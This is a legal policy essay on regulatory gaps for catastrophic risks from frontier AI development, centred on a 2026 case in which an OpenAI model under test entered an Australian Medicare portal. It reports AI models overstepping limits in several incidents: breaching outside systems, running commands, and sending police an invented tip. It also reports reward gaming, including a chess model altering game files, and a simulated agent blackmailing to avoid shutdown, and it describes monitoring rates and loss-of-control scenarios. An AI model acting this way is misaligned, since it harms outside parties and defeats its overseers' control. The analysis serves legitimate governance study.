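# Gaps in Existing Law for Catastrophic Risks from Developing Superhuman AI, Whatever Its Use

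## Risks that arise before an AI system is released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, and the newest models can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many developers expect this work to lead to superhuman AI, which would exceed human ability across most cognitive tasks.

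Most technology law takes effect when somebody sells or uses a product. A car maker is responsible for the cars it sells, and a hospital for the diagnostic software it uses. But some of the gravest harms researchers fear from frontier models could occur earlier, while the developer is still training a model, testing it, or running it for its own staff. Lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels have begun to write rules that apply to this period, but lawyers disagree about how much of it those rules cover.

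### How a frontier model is made

A model contains a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are set by training, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), described as an optimisation problem in which the developer's computers continuously adjust the weights to shrink the gap between what the model predicts and what happened. The first round of training for a frontier model uses thousands of specialised chips, typically for months. Later rounds reward the model for finishing tasks, many of which require a working computer with files to edit and programs to run. A model may therefore be taking actions, as well as predicting text, before its training is over. The trained model is stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough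 hardware can run it.

Developers do some of their testing while a model is still being trained. They want to know what abilities it has, including ones they don't want it to have, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a pathogen. To measure a skill like hacking, they have to let the model try to hack something.

The next stage is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The system is by then doing real work, and this can go on for months before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did (Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Internal deployment can also begin before training ends. Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to provisional internal use during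 the late stages of training, and more of its staff adopted them over time.

Release means making the model available to anyone outside the developer, as a service or as weights to download. A company may also keep a model for its own use and never release it.

### What makes a risk use-independent

A use-independent risk is a risk of harm from developing or holding a model, whatever its intended purpose and whether or not it is released. As a rough test, a risk is use-independent if it would remain after the developer cancelled the release and gave the model a different purpose.

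Most familiar AI harms arise only when a system is released or put to a particular use. A fraudster can get a chatbot to write convincing letters only if customers have access to it. Bad prediction software causes harm in a hospital only if the hospital relies on it. The California committee gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool, used at hundreds of American hospitals from 2017, which researchers later found had missed about two-thirds of cases. Any of those hospitals could have ended its own share of the risk by switching the tool off. Chatbots can have broad social effects, such as influencing what millions of people believe, only if millions of people talk to them.

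European law already contains something like this distinction. The EU's AI Act identifies "high-risk" systems by their function, for instance as a safety component in a product, but it sorts general-purpose models by their capabilities and calls the danger "systemic risk". Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk has become a stand-in for not knowing what these models will do, and that the Act leaves companies to decide much of what the term covers. The same objection applies to use-independent risk. An inspector can check how a hospital uses software much more easily than what a model might do some day, so the category is useful only if one can say how the harm would occur.

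### How harm could begin inside the company

A model may go beyond its limits while the developer is still training or testing it. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score, which is sometimes not the behaviour the developer wanted. Andrew Charlton, Australia's Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy, gave several examples in his speech *AI Safety Forum*. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI on a boat-racing game and rewarded it with points. The boat circled a lagoon, on fire, collecting points and never finishing the race. In 2025 researchers set leading models to beat a strong chess engine, and one that was losing altered the files that stored the positions of the pieces. In another test, an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) was running a fictional company's email when it found that an executive planned to shut it down. The agent resorted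 to blackmail in 96% of trials. Charlton added that this last case was a deliberately engineered simulation and that nobody had observed such behaviour in the real world.

Tests of an AI system can affect outsiders before the system is released. During an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, a group of AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A Korean forum post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), lists the breach among the reasons that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in September 2026 for slowing AI development. The breach was far from catastrophic, but the victim was an outside company, and no customer had misused anything. A 2026 incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, raised related legal questions.

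A worse possibility is loss of control during internal deployment, in which a system acts outside its developer's control and nobody can readily stop or correct it. An internal agent may hold passwords, run code on company servers and give instructions to other AI systems. If its goals were slightly wrong, it could use this access to weaken the monitoring around it or copy itself elsewhere. Kwon and Casper point out that when a system can call on other systems, modify the code they depend on and launch training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. A filter on inputs covers one part of it and a periodic audit another. An employee with the right permissions could also use an internal system to cause harm, either on purpose or through a badly written instruction.

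In *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported figures that Anthropic has published on how it monitors its AI agents. One monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000. Some of these may have been ordinary mistakes, such as careless deletions, and the count alone doesn't show how many were something worse. Another monitor checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review. A person sees only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. The rest of the sorting is automatic, so the process depends on how well the software ranks the transcripts.

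AI could also speed up the development of its own successors. Anthropic calls the end point recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its successor entirely by itself. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that the outcome was not inevitable. As development moves towards it, capabilities might improve faster than anyone can test them, and a flaw in one generation might pass into the next. Anthropic said, as The Decoder reported, that rare cases of misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) could compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood "until we lose control of them."

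A model's weights can be stolen even if the model behaves as intended. Because the weights are a file, a thief who copies them gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it. The thief can then retrain the copy to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. The risk begins as soon as a capable set of weights is stored, which may be months before release. If the company never releases the model, the risk lasts as long as the company keeps the file.

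### Where the definition strains

The risk that a model's weights will be stolen is use-independent. It exists because the developer holds the weights, and it is the same whether the developer meant the model for tutoring or drug discovery. Harm occurs only when someone uses the stolen model, and that later use is misuse. The distinction matters because only the developer can secure the weights, and a law against the thief's later crimes does nothing to make the developer secure them.

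On this reasoning, every dangerous object carries a risk that does not depend on its use, including a tank of chlorine or a vial of anthrax. That seems right, and it supports the category, because governments already control possession of some dangerous materials without waiting to see what the owner does with them. If a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights, however, whatever strangers then do with them results from a release, so it is not a pre-release risk even if the harm looks the same.

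Internal research is a harder case, because a company that sets a model to write training code is, in ordinary English, using it for a definite purpose. Pistillo shows that whether and why a company is using a model can matter a great deal in EU law, where one exemption covers AI that a company has developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, and another covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. How the AI statutes treat internal use is a large, separate question. A risk can be "use-independent" even when someone is using the model, as long as the danger does not depend on which use they have chosen. Loss of control meets that requirement reasonably well, because companies run internal systems in their legal and personnel departments as well as in research, and an agent with broad permissions is a hazard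 in any of them, though perhaps not an equal one.

The risk from using AI to speed up AI research fits less well with the others because it depends on one particular use. A model used only to draft employment contracts would not be building its successor. For legal purposes the risk still belongs with the others, since it involves no sale, customer or release and is the same whatever the successor is for. But the difference matters when drafting rules, because a duty that applies to holding a powerful model would cover different companies at different times from one that applies to using it for AI research.

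Finally, some risks that do not depend on how an AI system is used extend past its release. A hidden flaw from training may have no effect until millions of people have the model. Older kinds of law are more useful in such cases because the harm occurs after the model reaches the market, even though its cause dates from development.

### How internal versions differ from released ones

The model a company's engineers use can differ greatly from the public version, even when both use the same weights. Developers train released models to refuse harmful requests, and they add content filters and limits on use. Kwon and Casper write that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Companies have legitimate reasons to do this, since they know the employees who use these versions, and a model that refuses to discuss viruses is of little help to people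 testing whether it is dangerous.

Internal and customer-facing systems differ in access as much as in safeguards. Customers reach the model through an interface that meters and logs each request. An internal system may be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code and start new training runs, and staff can rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to other systems. It also changes constantly because no customer relies on a stable version, so the system in use in June may be quite different from the one assessed for safety in March.

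Outsiders see almost nothing of internal deployment. When a released model misbehaves, users complain, researchers publish their findings and journalists question the company. A model used only inside the company draws no such scrutiny, and governments learn about it when the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where American regulators keep inspectors on site, and with drug trials, where companies must submit their protocols before testing starts.

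### How much AI research AI now does

These risks matter more because companies now rely heavily on their internal models. Anthropic has said that its model Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, as The Decoder reported. However, code is only part of research, and a company can automate coding long before it automates the judgement that research requires.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that the AI did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew some 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July,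 including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. The rise since February is steep enough that it probably reflects a real change, but the 26% figure could be well off because Claude was in effect grading its own contribution.

A better check comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal performance data and about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the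 explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the central figure is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers. According to Globaia's summary, most of the speedup came from AI helping human researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

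METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help competitors move faster. Without that evidence, readers cannot reproduce the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

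### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In May 2025 the California committee described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote", though possibly catastrophic. Few of the people closest to the work would describe those risks so calmly now, though they still disagree a great deal about them.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report. In May, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported that report's conclusion, partly because a staff survey it relied on was small and loosely worded.

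Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, is much gloomier in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and expects that if it comes that fast it will probably kill everyone. He allows that the estimates could be wrong, that progress could hit some obstacle, or that the companies could stop. Anthropic holds that nobody knows whether alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, can keep up in that scenario. 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatures are evidence that these employees are worried, but not of how likely they think disaster is, since someone could sign without believing it likely.

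METR and Mowshowitz both accept that AI is speeding up AI research, and much of their disagreement is about what follows from that. A low estimate for last July's models is weak evidence about models several times more capable. Whether those arrive soon depends on whether the acceleration runs into a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or good research ideas. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year. Anthropic redacted METR's detailed analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

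## The 2026 Medicare portal incident in Australia

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model that nobody outside the company could use got into an Australian government website while looking for a statistic. It did little damage. The case matters here because it happened before any release, and because the affected organisation was in another country and heard nothing about it for 83 days.

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, publishes figures about the scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) described the intrusion as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

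### Training, testing or internal use

Press reports differed on what the model was doing at the time. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) put the breach "during training", while Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) put it during a health research task. The Australian government's own wording, in PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for a review of the incident, was that a non-public model had misbehaved on "an internet research task". (PM&C is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.)

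These descriptions are consistent because the health research task was an exercise that the model was doing as part of training and evaluation. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, places the incident "during internal training and evaluation", and *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) repeats most of the detail. OpenAI gives its models detailed research questions on many subjects, like those users might ask, so that they learn to find and interpret published information. One of these questions was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

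That phrase could mean that the run was training the model or only measuring it. The run was fairly clearly not internal deployment, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have needed a figure for skin medicines. The model was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. A legal duty that begins when a company deploys a model internally might therefore have come too late, and one that begins at release would never have applied.

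This was a use-independent risk by the rough test given earlier. No release was involved, so cancelling one could not have prevented the incident. Giving the model a different subject to research probably would not have helped either, because OpenAI later found that a model researching crime statistics had retrieved configuration data and operational logs from a state government system. But the model could not have reached Services Australia without live internet access, so the case is evidence about how developers run models in training and testing, and little evidence about the risk of merely holding a capable one.

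### What the model reached

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Parliament, reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. It turned to the Medicare portal at around four or five in the morning on 19 June, eastern Australian time, and found a way in that needed no account or password. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in California. According to OpenAI, the model then looked through technical information and source code, still trying to find the figure it had been looking for from the start.

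OpenAI's description of what the model took has changed. In its first email to Services Australia, on 10 September, the company's security team wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. According to the post of 28 September, as Gibson reproduced it, the model retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics, and also ran commands and wrote files on the system. OpenAI may have used "credentials" in different senses in the two statements. If not, the agency spent its first days working from a notice that was wrong on an important security point.

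OpenAI's review turned up three other Australian systems, and the conduct there was more ambiguous:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, the model used a public crime-mapping tool, which itself supplies the credentials for such requests, and got back the configuration data and logs mentioned above.
- Agents found an exposed access key to a reporting system of the Victorian Department of Health and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
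- What the agents downloaded from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already. Their attempts to get past its access controls failed.

OpenAI disclosed a further incident, involving the New South Wales national parks service, shortly before it appeared in Parliament in October.

Some security specialists doubted that the Medicare access was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that archived versions of the portal's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it unclear whether "hack" applied in its normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. OpenAI's post, published three days later, weakens this objection somewhat. A badly configured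 website could explain how the model got in, but it does less to explain the files the model wrote or its earlier attempts to get past the other agency's access controls. Albanese had also said that the portal repeatedly refused the model's requests before the model found a way around. The doubt still matters legally because computer offences usually depend on whether access was authorised.

### What harm followed

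OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records, deleted data or kept a way back in. Albanese told reporters that the incident was "minor" in terms of personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that he had earlier ruled out "broader compromises" to the government's network. The incident seems mainly to have taken up officials' time and reduced public trust. The government set up a task force and ordered departments to check their outdated computer systems urgently.

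Most of this account relies on OpenAI's reading of its own records. Services Australia's staff confirmed that the portal had the weakness, but that does not confirm what the model did with it.

The model acted outside its instructions, but the incident was neither a catastrophe nor a full loss of control. Nothing suggests that OpenAI could not have stopped the model had anyone been watching, and there is no sign that it had a goal of its own. It kept working on a routine question after running out of legitimate ways to answer it. That is much milder than the scenarios that worry researchers most, but a more capable model with the same habit, and with passwords to something more important than a statistics portal, could do much more harm.

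### How the government found out

The tabled documents, together with the public statements, give a fairly complete sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the Medicare portal. |
| July | OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face. OpenAI then begins reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs. |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare incident internally. |
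| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia. |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability. |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials learn of the incident. |
| 23 September | Albanese announces it publicly. |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes its apology. |
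| 6 October | OpenAI gives evidence to a parliamentary committee. |
| 10 November | The government releases the review's 18 recommendations and accepts them. |

The longest delay, 54 days, came before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. The Hugging Face breach had prompted OpenAI to review past runs, "billions" of them according to Information Age, and it found the intrusion only through that review. If that breach had not come to light, OpenAI might never have looked.

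Another 29 days passed between the internal record and the email. OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 in the morning to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody opened it for about a day and a half. OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", though it did say that one of its models had found and used the weakness, and it offered a briefing. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

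The government then took nine days to get the news from that inbox to the Prime Minister's office, partly because of a weekend and partly because of routine checks that the report was genuine. Technical staff rightly treated the problem as a flaw to fix, but it took longer for anyone to see that it was also a matter for ministers. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September, more than three months after the intrusion.

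### OpenAI's evidence to Parliament

OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing planned for 1 October, citing short notice, and the hearing did not go ahead. Five days later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. He opened with an apology, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), and said that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that its first responses "fell short".

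Committee members asked why OpenAI had sent the notice to a public inbox. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon said staff had thought of it as a technical situation and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Kwon added that, in retrospect, it would have been better to go directly to government officials. His explanation is believable, and it fits how security researchers normally report flaws to one another. But they are usually reporting a weakness they found in someone else's system, while OpenAI was also reporting what its own model had done with such a weakness.

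Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now reports such incidents immediately and has a system for intervening at once when its agents prove capable of unauthorised actions. The company had already announced tighter network restrictions, more monitoring and new controls on live internet access during research. It also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local task force. These measures are sensible, and the ones on network access address the cause most directly. But the measures are voluntary, and Australian law does not stop OpenAI from dropping them.

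Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, appeared before the committee on the same day. He said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding any unauthorised contact between its models and Australian government systems. He could not speak for what customers had done with the models, because Anthropic keeps no data for some customers. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through the force's online form during a test. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The two incidents are quite different in kind, but in both, a model under test affected a public body that had no part in the test, and that body learned of it months later.

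### What the rapid review found

The government had commissioned its review in September. PM&C led it with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's cyber and signals intelligence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia itself. Beyond the portal itself, PM&C was to report on what AI companies should have to disclose, to whom and how fast, and on whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement were enough to deter such incidents.

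PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice were inadequate, although it described the company's engagement since then as constructive. It added that the government should demand major improvements in how AI companies report incidents, because developers see far more of their models' abilities and behaviour than anyone else does, and governments depend on them for information they cannot get any other way. In the Medicare case, Services Australia learned from OpenAI's email that a model had been inside its portal.

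PM&C wanted cooperation with the companies to remain the foundation of policy, as it is in Australian cyber security, but did not think it would be enough. Because the market rewards companies for building more capable systems quickly, regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety, with meaningful consequences for harmful conduct and international work on common standards. PM&C also expects more incidents, because the behaviour of advanced systems will probably remain hard to predict, monitor and control, and even the companies do not know the full range of the risks.

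PM&C also criticised the government's own performance. Agencies had designed and tested their procedures for malicious cyber activity, and those procedures worked poorly for an intrusion that no person had intended. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so nobody considered its wider policy and legal implications early on. PM&C thought the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about how prepared Australia was. That judgement seems fair. PM&C is the department at the centre of the government under review, and it worked with the agency whose portal the model had entered, but the finding does not flatter either of them.

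### The recommendations for developers

Much of the review concerns how government runs itself, such as sharing information between agencies and retiring old technology. Recommendations 1 to 4 and 8 are among those relevant to developers.

Under the first, the government would build closer ties with frontier developers, including through secondments and technical placements. Under the second, it would keep encouraging them to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, with the stated aim of maximising its leverage over them. That aim suggests its leverage is limited now, because OpenAI is an American company and a government has much less control over training in another country than over training on its own soil.

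Recommendation 3 is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour" as well as intrusions by agents. This could cover much of the period before release, since a model can misbehave in a test without touching any outside system. How much it would have helped in June depends on when the reporting period begins. If it begins when the company discovers an incident, a reporting duty could have saved at most the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. OpenAI failed to notice the incident during the 54 days before that, and only a duty to monitor models during training and testing would have shortened that delay.

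Recommendation 4 would make it easier for companies to disclose both incidents and near misses. It suggests protecting those that do, with rules similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. The failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare are the sort of near miss that nobody outside OpenAI would hear about without disclosure. Recommendation 8, which asks officials to explore new criminal offences for developers, could undermine this protection, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet. The two recommendations can coexist if the law protects prompt disclosure and punishes concealment, but the distinction will need careful drafting.

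The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but this commits it to less than it might seem. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the proposals contain no reporting rule or start date, and those on reporting and criminal law use the verbs "consider" and "explore". The government also announced a new AI safety regulator and said it would consider six duties for AI companies in legislation it plans to introduce in 2027 (So, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, 2026).

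Not everyone agrees that existing law left a gap. White reported that Carly Kind, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, said many AI companies asking for more regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already", and that cyber security rules in particular are directly relevant to what frontier companies do. If Kind is right, part of the trouble in June was that nobody applied the existing rules. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the incident would have breached the government's proposed laws.

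## What counts as a gap in the law

Kind argues that existing rules already covered much of what went wrong in the Medicare incident. Whether that is right depends partly on what one means by a gap. The definition matters because a legislature can fix a missing rule but can do much less about a regulator that ignores existing ones.

A regulatory gap is a risk that the law could address but does not, because no rule applies, the rule applies too late, or nobody can enforce it. Addressing a risk means making the harm less likely, so a right to compensation counts only to the extent that the prospect of paying makes people more careful. As a rough check, the law has a gap if the risk would be about as large even if every court and agency had enough staff and money and did its job well under today's law.

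General laws can cover new technologies, so the lack of a law about AI is not by itself a gap. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) retells a joke by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) gives the example of someone who invents the first "thingamabob" and must still obey commercial law when selling it and pay damages after hitting somebody with it.

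Both of those rules, however, apply only after a triggering event, which is a sale in commercial law and an injury in the law of injuries. An inventor who builds a dangerous device and keeps it in the workshop has triggered neither. Crootof and Ard describe an example from American gun law. The federal licensing rules for gun makers cover people who manufacture guns for sale or distribution, but not people who make a gun for themselves. That mattered little when making a working gun at home took money and skill, but 3D printers have made it much easier. Similarly, a law triggered by a sale would not cover a frontier model that its developer never releases.

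### Seven kinds of gap

The table sorts gaps by the reason the law fails. The examples are hypothetical.

| Kind of gap | AI example |
|---|---|
| No rule applies | A country's AI law covers models offered to the public, and a developer keeps its model for its own staff. |
| A rule applies only after harm | Victims of a blackout caused by an AI agent can sue, but nobody could have made the developer restrain the agent beforehand. |
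| The rule needs a fault no one had | Hacking is a crime only if a person intends it, and an agent breaks into a hospital network without anyone meaning it to. |
| The authority cannot know | A regulator may halt dangerous training runs, but developers need not tell it when a model fails a safety test. |
| The authority knows but cannot act | A government institute finds that a model can help design a pathogen, and has no power to make the developer secure the weights. |
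| No authority is responsible | The privacy, consumer and telecommunications regulators each correctly conclude that a model copying itself between servers is outside their remit. |
| The sanction is too small to matter | A developer that expects to earn billions by finishing first skips a required test and pays a fine of $200,000. |

One risk can involve several of these gaps, and closing one may expose another. For example, a duty to report failed safety tests achieves little if the agency that receives the reports has no power to issue orders.

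Legal scholars have classified these problems in other ways. Bennett Moses lists four that follow technological change: a need for special new laws, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules whose justification has disappeared. Gaps include the cases that need a new law and those where an existing rule covers too little. She says less about regulators. Crootof and Ard add "institutional uncertainties", which include cases where no existing body has the authority, competence or legitimacy to govern something new. Their example is American railways in the 1880s. Congress wanted fair shipping rates but lacked the expertise to set them and doubted that courts could keep up case by case, so it created a specialist commission in 1887.

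Legislatures and courts have closed gaps of other kinds too. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, describes how English and American courts began in the mid-nineteenth century to accept convictions without proof of intent or negligence for offences such as selling adulterated food and polluting waterways. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) needed a statute because, although its British pioneers broke no law, no law expressly authorised their work. Parliament passed a framework for it in 1990, twelve years after the first IVF birth.

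### Rare and very large harms

Twelve years was a tolerable wait for IVF, but it might be too long for a technology whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Noam Kolt borrows Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that market forces are unlikely to deal with such risks from AI, because developers are under pressure to outpace one another and would not bear most of the cost of a disaster.

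This makes rules that apply only after harm much weaker than they are elsewhere. Car accidents are common, so courts and insurers can adjust as cases come in, and a lawsuit over this year's brakes makes next year's safer. A catastrophe may come without a series of earlier cases to learn from. Penalties are also weaker, because a company can't pay more than it has, however great the harm.

Kolt found three gaps in the American and European proposals of the time, concerning general-purpose systems, proliferation and misuse, and damage to social and political institutions. The EU has since narrowed the one for general-purpose systems, as the AI Act now has rules for such models. Kolt was writing mainly about harm from the widespread adoption of unsafe AI, so the argument covers use-independent risks only in part. (Kwon and Casper use "gap" more narrowly again, for three failings in how AI rules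 treat internal deployment.)

Finding a gap requires saying which risk the law fails to address. This is difficult for black swans, because nobody can describe an unforeseeable event, but lawmakers can still describe a route to harm, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control. Public health officials similarly prepare for epidemics without knowing which virus will cause the next one.

### Weak enforcement

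Enforcement is weak when an authority has the powers it needs but doesn't use them, or uses them badly. Brownsword (2019), in *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors*, treats this as a separate problem from "regulatory connection", his term for knowing when to engage with a new technology and keeping the law up to date as it changes. The causes of weak enforcement he lists include regulators who lack technical knowledge, or who can afford to write rules but not to monitor compliance. Companies may also resist rules that go against their interests. If a regulator has the power to inspect a developer's training logs but employs nobody who can read them, it needs to hire people who can, and a new statute would do little to help.

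Crootof and Ard, by contrast, count underenforcement as one way a law can fall short of its purpose, because new technology can make violations harder to catch, as encrypted messaging did for the police. They have a point, because detection can become so difficult that no realistic budget would be enough. The authority then cannot know what is happening, which is a gap. If more money and effort would fix this without new powers, the problem is weak enforcement rather than a gap.

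### Law whose meaning is unclear

Bennett Moses considers law uncertain when informed lawyers do not broadly agree on the legal consequences of known conduct, or when there are powerful legal arguments for more than one answer. This uncertainty is a matter of degree and is different from not knowing what happened.

One of her examples is *Davis v. Davis*, in which a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave the wife custody. An appeal court ordered joint control. The state's Supreme Court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property and settled the dispute by weighing the couple's interests. The courts resolved the case even though no statute covered the question. A regulator's guidance or a short amendment can often settle such a question more quickly.

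Crootof and Ard use "gap" for situations where it is unclear whether any existing law applies, which makes a gap one form of uncertainty. For catastrophic risk, it is more useful to distinguish gaps from uncertainty, because a court can interpret the terms of an existing law but can hardly set up an inspectorate. Unclear law can still be as bad as a gap in practice. Courts usually settle a question only when a dispute reaches them, and if the dispute is about a catastrophe, the ruling comes too late to prevent it. Until then, developers have a strong incentive to prefer the interpretation that costs them least.

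### Deliberate choices not to regulate

Legislators sometimes consider a risk and decide not to legislate. According to Crootof and Ard, they may want to encourage innovation or save limited time for more pressing problems. That decision can prove right. In the late 1960s and 1970s, some international lawyers proposed entire treaty systems to govern weather control, a technology that never arrived.

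A deliberate choice by legislators may leave people exposed to the same danger as an oversight would. Pointing out an oversight may be enough to get it corrected, but someone who objects to a choice has to argue that the legislators' reasons were bad or no longer hold. The best evidence of a choice is an express exemption or a record that legislators debated the risk. The absence of a rule is weak evidence of a choice, because the rule would also be absent if nobody had thought about the matter.

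### Does calling it a gap assume the answer?

The word "gap" suggests something that ought to be filled, so a critic can fairly object that calling the absence of a rule a gap assumes there should be one. Crootof and Ard acknowledge that the word has this effect. In an example they borrow from a colleague's class, the first houseboat could fall under the rules for both houses and boats, or it could be a new thing with no rules of its own. Calling the situation a gap strengthens the case for new law, while calling it an overlap strengthens the case for clarifying existing law.

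In *Regulating the new*, Leenes (2026) criticizes the "knee-jerk reaction" of demanding new rules for each new technology before finding out what existing rules do. He notes that companies do this too, and that when Uber asked for regulation, it meant regulation to its own advantage. Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that laws written in fear of new technology entrench established companies and suppress experiments, and that the general tools of the common law are best for governing technological change. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) make a milder argument in *Regulatory connection I*, warning against overstating a "regulatory void". They expect that some safety rules and general doctrines such as product liability will probably apply. Where the law is unclear, there may still be a default that either lets people go ahead or requires them to get permission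 first.

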